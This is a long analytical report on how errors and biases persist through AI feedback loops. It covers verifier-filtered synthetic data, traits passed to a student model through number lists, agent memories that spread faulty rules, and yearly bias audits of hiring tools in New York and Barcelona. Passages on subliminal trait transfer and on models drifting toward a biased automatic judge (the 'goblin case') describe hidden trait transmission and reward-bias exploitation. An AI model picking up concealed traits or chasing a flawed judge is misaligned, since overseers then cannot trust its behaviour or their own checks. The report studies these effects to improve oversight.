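Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed why an outside check on a model's answers can work. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe certain properties of a matrix, and had it generate 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was correct to within 1% for 60.4% of the problems, but the candidate that the model rated most likely was correct for only 19.2%. An outside check could therefore add a lot by picking out correct answers that the model did not rate highest.

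The check does not have to be perfect. In a simplified setting with two possible labels and unlimited data, let p be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Feng and colleagues proved that a model trained on the remaining examples becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

This condition means the verifier keeps more correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones. If it also keeps 30% of the wrong ones, the training data contain 360 correct labels and 180 wrong ones, and the model learns the right rule. If it keeps 70% of the wrong ones, the data contain 420 wrong labels, and the model learns the opposite rule. The result therefore depends on the verifier's error rates, though in real training the change is more gradual.

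A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In a test on news summaries by the language model Llama-2, Feng and colleagues got worse results when the newer Llama-3 selected the training examples than when Llama-2 selected them itself.

A model trained repeatedly on synthetic data filtered by a verifier can take on the verifier's bias. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), covers a verifier that accepts data close to what it would expect and rejects the rest. They proved for linear regression that repeated training can move the model's estimate towards the verifier's, even if the verifier's is wrong. Apart from random noise, each round of training multiplies the distance between the two estimates by a factor below one.

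Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the first model's estimate is 8. If the distance to the verifier halves each time, the model's estimates are:

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the verifier | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

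The model gets closer to the truth in the first two rounds and moves further away in the later ones. A reviewer who used the same verifier to measure progress would see an improvement in every round. The goblin case was similar, since the Nerdy reward was also an automatic judge with an unnoticed bias, and the models moved towards that bias.

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a first model on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the synthetic images that a verifier rated as most realistic. On a standard error score for images, where lower is better, the best model reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier was trained on those 60,000 images, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or got worse.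 The verifier also rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, which is another way to lose rare cases.

Synthetic data is therefore well worth checking, especially where a program can test answers directly, as with code or mathematics. For summaries, advice or style, the verifier is usually a person or a model with its own preferences. Someone then needs to re-evaluate the verifier too, by comparing its choices with evidence that did not shape those preferences.

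### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A verifier that reads each example can catch false statements and unwanted words, but some traits may pass from one model to another through data that contain neither. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment.

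Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less consistently in a model whose parameters are public.

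One proposed explanation is that a model's preferences and the numbers it generates depend partly on the same parameters. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training the student to match those numbers may also increase the student's preference for cats.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was weak when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same introductory prompt as in training, compared with 8.9% before training.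 Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

These findings make subliminal learning look less like a general danger of synthetic data. But they do not rule it out in commercial systems, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works and LoRA is common in services that let customers adapt a model.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) looked for wider effects in five open models. They gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, animals or cities and measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers from the students. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. The gains tended to go to related answers. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could make its student favour green. In one model, traits also passed through solutions to maths problems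 and computer code.

The study used LoRA throughout, so its results are not evidence against the objection that the effect disappears with full training. It also measured changes in probability, which can be too small to affect the text a model produces. This may be why Zhao and Zhong detected related traits in a Llama 3.1 model, while Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in that family. In both studies, the teacher and student started from the same model.

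The related traits make a reviewer's job harder. Someone who tested the student only for a love of emerald could miss the shift towards green, and reading the number lists would reveal neither. OpenAI could remove the goblins from its training examples because they were visible in the text, but no word filter would find a preference for cats in a list of numbers. A developer who knows which model wrote the data can instead test that model for unwanted traits before using its output, then test the student for a broad range of them afterwards.

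## AI agents that reuse their own past work

A model's habits can carry over when developers train a new model, but an AI agent with stored memory can repeat an error without any change to its model. The software around the model saves a record of each task, or asks the model to draw a short rule from it. Before a new task, the software picks out the saved items that look most relevant and adds them to the model's instructions. If one of those items contains a mistake, an agent that handles a hundred tasks a day can spread it widely within a week.

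Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe such a case from a memory system that IBM uses in its products. They tested it on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments and similar tasks. The apps deliver long lists one page at a time, and several runs led to the same rule: keep asking for pages until one has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the default page held only 5 items, so it mistook the first page for the last and failed a task that it had passed without memory.

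The system counted how many separate lessons supported each rule, and this rule had a high count. Jayaram and colleagues point out that the count measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct.

### Copying past examples

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save whole examples instead of rules. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a saved one, the agent's output usually resembled the saved output too. This tendency, which the researchers call experience-following, lets an agent reuse good work but also makes it copy mistakes.

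Each agent began with a small set of examples, and the researchers varied what it could add. These are the resulting success rates:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that passed an automatic check by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

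Two of the agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. The automatic check helped a lot with health records, but the driving agent still did worse with it than with a fixed memory. The strict check stood in for a human reviewer, but the researchers simulated it by comparing outputs with the known answers. The last row therefore shows what a nearly infallible reviewer could achieve by checking every task, including more than 2,000 for health records.

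To measure the effect of copied errors, Xiong and colleagues also gave the driving agent an error-free memory. The agent retrieved the same examples, but the researchers had replaced its past outputs with the correct paths. Any difference in performance came from errors in the saved outputs, not from the choice of examples. From the start, the agent did worse with its own outputs than with the correct paths. The gap widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the automatic check. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own outputs than with the correct paths.

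The researchers later deleted examples that the agent had used several times with poor results, and the effect depended on how good the judge was. With the strict judge, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the automatic judge, it fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because that judge also removed useful examples.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The driving agent showed similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

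### How a faulty rule can survive its own deletion

Rules can carry an error further than examples can, because an agent may write new rules from work that the old rules shaped. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A faulty rule leads the agent to take a wrong action, which the software records. When the model later draws lessons from that record, it can write a new rule with the same fault, even if it never sees the old one.

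IBM's rule about pages illustrates this. Suppose the agent has to find the largest of 12 payments, listed in random order, but reads only the first five and reports the largest of those. This answer is right five times out of 12, and when it is, the software saves the run as a success. From that record, the model might infer a new rule, that the list of payments fits on one page. If an engineer then deletes the original rule, the record and the new rule remain.

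Wang and colleagues break the chance of this happening into three parts. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new rule include one made under a faulty rule. Let α be the chance that a rule drawn from such records is itself faulty, and η the chance that the agent then stores it. The chance that one round of rule-writing adds a faulty descendant is

q × α × η.

With invented values of 40%, 30% and 50%, the formula gives 6%. Developers can lower any of the three values by leaving out affected records, drawing rules more carefully or checking rules before storing them. Deleting the first rule keeps it out of future records but does not change existing ones. The formula describes a single round, so it does not imply that errors must increase from one round to the next.

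The direct evidence for error reproduction is weak. The researchers flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, so both an ancestor and its descendant could be flagged even if neither caused the failures. The paper also does not report how many rules were in each group.

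### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps records of its past tasks but no rules. For each new task, it retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. The guidance can be a pattern of actions, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid, and the agent chooses among these options by how well each has worked before. Afterwards, it saves a record of the new task and discards the guidance.

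They tested this design on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent controls with text commands. Each agent learned from 500 practice attempts and then tried 134 new tasks:

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| ExpeL, an earlier method that stores rules | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Stored rules only | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
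| Stored records only | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Stored records and rules | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Anti-Persistence | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

The paper's title fits only some of the results in this table. ExpeL failed badly with Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models, but it raised the success rates of the other two by 18 and 24 percentage points. Even Llama-4-Scout did better with the researchers' own version of stored rules than with no memory. The paper also doesn't trace ExpeL's failure to error reproduction, so Llama-4-Scout may have been too weak to write or apply rules well.

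A better test of the remedy changes only whether the agent keeps its guidance. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent succeeded on 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding also helped both models in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Across three benchmarks and three models, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored records and 49.0% for stored rules, and it needed the fewest model calls on average.

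However, an error can still return through the records, since they include actions the agent took under bad guidance. The agent also has to work out good rules again each time. Storing them can help a lot. In IBM's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of AppWorld tasks without memory and 89.3% with all 191 of its stored rules. But IBM drew those rules from a fixed set of runs before the test, so the loop that worries Wang and colleagues could not develop.

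Checking rules before storage is a less drastic option. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule for the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Errors that come from rewriting

Many systems merge and rewrite their rules after every task to keep the memory short. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this can introduce errors even when every record is correct. They chose 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and gave it the correct solutions to write lessons from. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 52.6% by the tenth pass. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

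The rewriting caused the damage because it merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Model collapse involves a similar loss of detail.

More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let several of them manage their own memory over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still a net gain. Anyone who evaluated these memories only once, near the peak, would have approved them. The researchers recommend keeping the original records and rewriting lessons only when there is a reason to.

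But rewriting can also remove errors. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in conversations with two small models and followed it for 12 turns. The error gradually disappeared from a memory that the model kept rewriting, but mostly remained in one that stored each exchange separately. A developer who keeps the original records, as Zhang and colleagues advise, therefore needs another way to correct errors in them.

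### False records that look like evidence

A false record is hard to notice because the agent can cite it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that remembers long conversations containing text and images. In 133 cases, they changed a fact in its memory to a plausible wrong value and let the conversation continue. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts.

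The assistant then answered 45% of the questions about those facts incorrectly, compared with 2% in the control. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted an affected record as evidence. The false value was still in memory at the end of the conversation in 80% of cases. It raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the correct fact was not available elsewhere, but by only 10 points when it was.

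The researchers had the model check wrong answers that came from false values. When they didn't tell it the answers were wrong, it found no error in two-thirds of them. When they did, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered rather than the false values, because the record seemed to support the answer.

MemDoctor, the researchers' repair method, has the model look for each fact it needs in the retrieved records, then in the rest of the memory and in earlier versions of the records. If necessary, it rewrites a record from the original conversation. In a test on 1,711 questions with no planted errors, MemDoctor corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%, a useful but modest gain. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a check against memory will accept a wrong value if all the records agree on it, and that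 finding such errors probably requires a signal from outside. Testing a model against its own past refusals has the same problem.

An error can also persist after it has mostly stopped appearing in ordinary answers. In one model that Xiao and colleagues tested, the planted error at first raised the share of answers containing it by 58 percentage points, but after 12 turns by only 4. Direct questions about the fact continued to produce the error for longer. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect, restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. A user who corrects an assistant in conversation may therefore leave most of the problem in place. But the researchers made these repairs from a clean copy they already had, and a developer would first have to find out what the correct memory was.

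### Linking each lesson to its source

If the software keeps the record behind each lesson, the agent can check the lesson before acting on it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, WikiTrace. The agent sees a list of short lessons, each linked to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record. It is instructed to open these if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

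The researchers first examined 355 cases in which agents with various kinds of memory failed tasks that the agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item itself was wrong in 20% of all cases. For example, one rule for a household task was that the job was done once an object sat beside a lit lamp, although the run that produced the rule contradicted it. In the other traced failures, the agent had applied a sound lesson where it did not belong, misused it or overlooked a better one.

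Over eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. On tasks that the agent could usually solve without memory, adding the links reduced the failure rate from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5%. Some of these failures are due to chance, since the agent failed 9.7% of the time when it was run again on such tasks without memory. Both kinds of memory therefore made the agent more reliable overall, but the links added a smaller improvement than the lessons and raised the cost per task by about 17%.

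This is good evidence for keeping a provenance record. A link to the source run only makes checking possible, though, and that run may itself contain the mistake. Lee and colleagues also built each memory once and left it unchanged, so they did not test whether links stop errors from building up over many rounds.

Information about where rules came from is easy to lose. An early version of IBM's software dropped it when merging rules, and nobody noticed at first. The software now compares the total number of supporting lessons before and after each merge.

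### What human reviewers could add

The researchers reworded IBM's faulty rule about pages by hand, so that the agent was instructed to set the page limit itself and continue until it received an empty page. The agent then passed the task it had failed, and its success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. That gain is only about four tasks, which Jayaram and colleagues would normally treat as noise, so passing the previously failed task is better evidence that the repair worked.

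Reviewing every rule this way would be difficult. IBM's system drew 290 lessons from 147 runs and merged them into 191 rules. At two minutes each, a person could read those rules in a little over six hours. But at the same rate, an agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day would produce nearly 2,000 lessons a day, which would take about 66 hours to read. Reading might also not be enough, because the rule about pages sounds sensible to anyone who does not know the default page size. By the time of a monthly review, the agent would have used a new rule many times and perhaps drawn others from it.

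Software can do much of the routine work. It can check results wherever a task has a clear test of success, look for rules that contradict each other, and compare a rule with the run it came from. It can also keep a list of the rules the agent had in view during each task. If someone finds a faulty rule, the software can use this list to set aside every record and rule that may derive from it. Some of these will be sound, because the list shows which rules the agent saw, not which ones influenced it. Developers can re-examine them before deleting anything.

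If a task can be repeated safely, as in a simulation or on a copy of a database, developers can run it again with the agent's memory switched off, which is hard to do with decisions in a hospital or a visa office. Doing this for randomly chosen tasks creates a comparison group that shows whether the memory helps and which rules do harm. Each task needs several repetitions because agents' results vary so much between runs. In IBM's tests, about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse when the same agent tried them again. The test is unsuitable for actions with real consequences, such as sending a payment.

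Human review is most useful where these methods have no reliable answer to compare against. People can use evidence outside the memory to establish what was true. They can also check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions, since Xiong and colleagues found that a poor judge could make deletion harmful. Finally, they can review the rules that affect high-stakes actions or that the agent uses most often. Frequently used rules are worth reviewing early because an error in one will affect more tasks.

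Most of this review has to happen in response to events, such as a new rule, a failed task or a user's correction. Slower checks, such as comparing the agent with and without its memory, are better done on fixed dates. That comparison would have exposed the gradual decline that Zhang and colleagues observed. If nobody can supply an outside check, it is safer to stop the agent from adding to its own memory. Jayaram and colleagues write that they would not let a memory system update itself unattended without some signal of whether its rules are correct or still current.

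## New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few working tests of compulsory periodic review. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an AI hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in a guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to assess applicants or candidates for promotion, including at the first screening, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules define this narrowly. Software meets the definition only if the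 employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Software whose score counts only as much as the interview therefore seems to be exempt.

The auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors.

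Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their website. It gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city 10 business days before using the tool. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), and DLA Piper puts the maximum at $1,500 per violation per day.

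These penalties are for missing audits and notices, not for bad results. The law does not require an employer to do anything in response to an audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

### What an impact ratio can and cannot reveal

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 200 of the men and 180 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.90. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

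The ratio does not depend on whether the selections were sound. Suppose half of the men and half of the women could do the job well, and compare a good tool with one that picks people at random:

| | Good tool | Random tool |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 200 | 200 |
| Suitable men among them | 190 | 100 |
| Women advanced | 180 | 180 |
| Suitable women among them | 170 | 90 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |

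An audit also would not show whether a tool had learned from its own earlier selections. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics built its tools, which assess applicants through online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. If an employer retrained such a model on employees the tool had helped choose, the tool's own selections would become training labels. A tool that wrongly rejected cautious people could then keep doing so after every retraining, and if cautious people were equally common among men and women, the impact ratio could stay at 1.

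The yearly figure can also obscure changes between audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and the tool always advances 50 of the men. It advances 45 of the women each month for ten months, then a faulty update cuts this to 30 for the last two. The ratio in those two months is 0.60, but the ratio for the whole year is 0.85.

The law also allows auditors to combine different jobs, which has a similar effect. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics assessed between 2018 and 2022. The tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But about one in ten individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true figures could differ.

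The same study found a problem that comparing groups would not reveal. pymetrics kept applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days when they applied for other jobs. Among people who applied for ten positions, the tools rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Some may have been unsuitable for all ten. But if a game had measured someone inaccurately, several employers could have relied on the same error.

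### The audits that employers posted

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and found them for about 5%. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an outsider cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that ignores the law.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96% were above 0.8. But an employer with a low ratio may be more inclined to decide that the law does not apply to it and post no audit. The posted audits may therefore be no more representative of all hiring tools than a bank's approved loans are of all loan applications.

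For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 96% because one audit can contain many ratios.

Most audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool advanced s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

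s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool advanced 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 37.5%, if all 20 were women and were rejected, to 54.2%, if all 20 were women and were selected. At the lower rate, the impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. That falls to 28% if the unknown applicants belong to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The second figure is more realistic, but many audits are still inconclusive.

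Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real records, and the city sets no standards for such data. One audit used randomly generated scores, so its results had nothing to do with how the tool treated applicants.

The yearly requirement did not always produce a new audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one, which made it harder to see what had changed. The researchers recommend a central public archive and a ban on overwriting old audits.

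### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

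Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a company that conducts such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison does not show how many other employers should have published one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had also made little use of its formal investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

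DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The state's auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Six months before the review came out, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few complaints about the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap. The low number of complaints was weak evidence of compliance if most complaints could fail to reach the department. Applicants also often do not know that a tool has screened them, according to the New York State Comptroller's newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025).

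According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, review audits more rigorously and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It would not investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process to find violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. DCWP argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The argument about resources is reasonable, but the one about evidence is not convincing because the department had largely not looked for any.

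Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP, which Sam Levine took over in January 2026, has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. But the early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' fees, not AI hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirement.

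Colorado also had a yearly review but repealed it. Connecticut's new law draws on New York's. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the Connecticut law requires employers to tell people about a tool, not to have it audited.

### Five years of records from Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), published in August, argues for measuring fairness continuously. It examines Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

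Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages and looked for possible sources of bias in each. The records allowed measurement at only some of them:

| Stage | What the study could measure | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer sends a vacancy | Its sector, pay and hours | Any check of the requirements for bias |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Nothing | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
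| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Nothing | The terms |
| 4. The platform searches | Nothing directly | Its matching method and the filters used |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | Who was matched | Who was left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | Shortlisting rates for different groups | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. The employer decides | The make-up of those recorded as hired | Systematic data on interviews and decisions |

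The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women were less likely than men to be shortlisted for better-paid and full-time jobs:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
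| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap between women and men was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, where 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men were shortlisted. Vacancies matched to women had a minimum salary that was on average €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women were matched to lower-paid vacancies in 15 of 20 sectors. In property and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

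People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but absent from the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data set. The study also found much lower shortlisting rates for non-binary and foreign candidates. Galdón-Clavell treats these results as tentative, partly because the data included only 285 entries for non-binary candidates and 242 for people from outside the EU.

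The study does not show what caused the gaps. It had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, and it could not separate the effects of the platform from those of the analysts. One person can appear in many pairings, so the significance tests may overstate how certain the results are.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap even if the ratio of women's rate to men's stayed the same. If the numbers of men and women were roughly equal, that ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have fallen to about 3.3 points. Women's rate therefore improved relative to men's, but the improvement is smaller than it looks when measured in percentage points.

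### Yearly audits and continuous monitoring

Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit at one point in time captures "a snapshot of a moving target". An audit in 2017 would have found a large gap and an audit in 2022 a small one, but neither would have shown the trend. She proposes that organisations measure fairness continuously while a system is in use and follow set procedures when a gap becomes too large. This would let them act on a problem sooner and give later auditors a continuous record. She wants this monitoring to supplement independent audits.

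Galdon Clavell also has a commercial interest in the subject. She founded and runs Eticas, which developed software to help employers comply with Local Law 144. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes that software. Her proposal leaves room for outside companies to support the monitoring.

The Barcelona results are good evidence against relying on a single audit, but weaker evidence against relying on yearly ones. The study measured the trend once a year, so a series of comparable yearly audits would have found it too. Finding the gaps in better-paid and full-time jobs required a more detailed analysis, not a more frequent one. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York's would have missed these gaps, which is plausible because the law does not require results by pay, hours or age. However, such an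 audit would measure whom a tool selects, not whom employers eventually hire, so its results might have been less reassuring than the overall hiring figures.

A better argument for continuous monitoring is that it finds problems sooner. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and a tool normally advances half of each group. One month after the yearly audit, an update reduces the number of women advanced from 50 to 30 a month. By the next audit, the tool will have rejected 220 women it would have advanced before the update. A monthly check would probably detect the change within a month or two.

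But monthly figures are noisier. Even if the tool still treated both groups equally, one group's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about one month in nine. An employer could avoid most of these false alarms by responding only to statistically significant differences. But if the tool advanced 50 men in a month, the number of women it advanced would have to fall to 36 before that month's difference was significant. Combining several months makes smaller gaps detectable but gives up some of the speed of monthly checks.

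A more serious weakness of monitoring is that the organisation being judged usually does it. That organisation chooses the measurements and the threshold for an alarm, and it may have reasons not to publish the results. Barcelona Activa did not record the search terms its analysts used, so monitoring based on its records could not have shown whether those terms excluded people unfairly. A yearly audit gives an outsider a set time to ask for such records and gives the public a result to compare with the last one. New York often lost these benefits because employers could decide that the law did not cover them, auditors could use poor data, and the city rarely checked their work. More frequent audits under the same rules would have had the same faults.

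The two methods therefore work best together. The employer can measure selection rates throughout the year and keep the records, and an independent auditor can check those records and how the employer responded to alarms. But if both look only at selection rates, both will miss a tool that wrongly rejects the same share of every group. As with the loans a bank refuses, finding that error requires evidence about the people the tool rejected.

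## Laws and guidance that require, delay or drop regular review

New York's yearly audit is unusual because it gives every employer it covers the same deadline. Most other rules on automated decisions let the organisation that runs the system decide when to review it, or require a review only when someone asks for one. In 2026, the European Union postponed its rules on feedback loops, and both Colorado and the American bank regulators dropped a yearly review.

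| Rule | What starts a check | Object of the check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A schedule the department chooses, or a change to the system | The impact assessment and the system's outcomes | In force |
| EU AI Act | Continuing duties, mainly on the supplier | The system, its data and its performance | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
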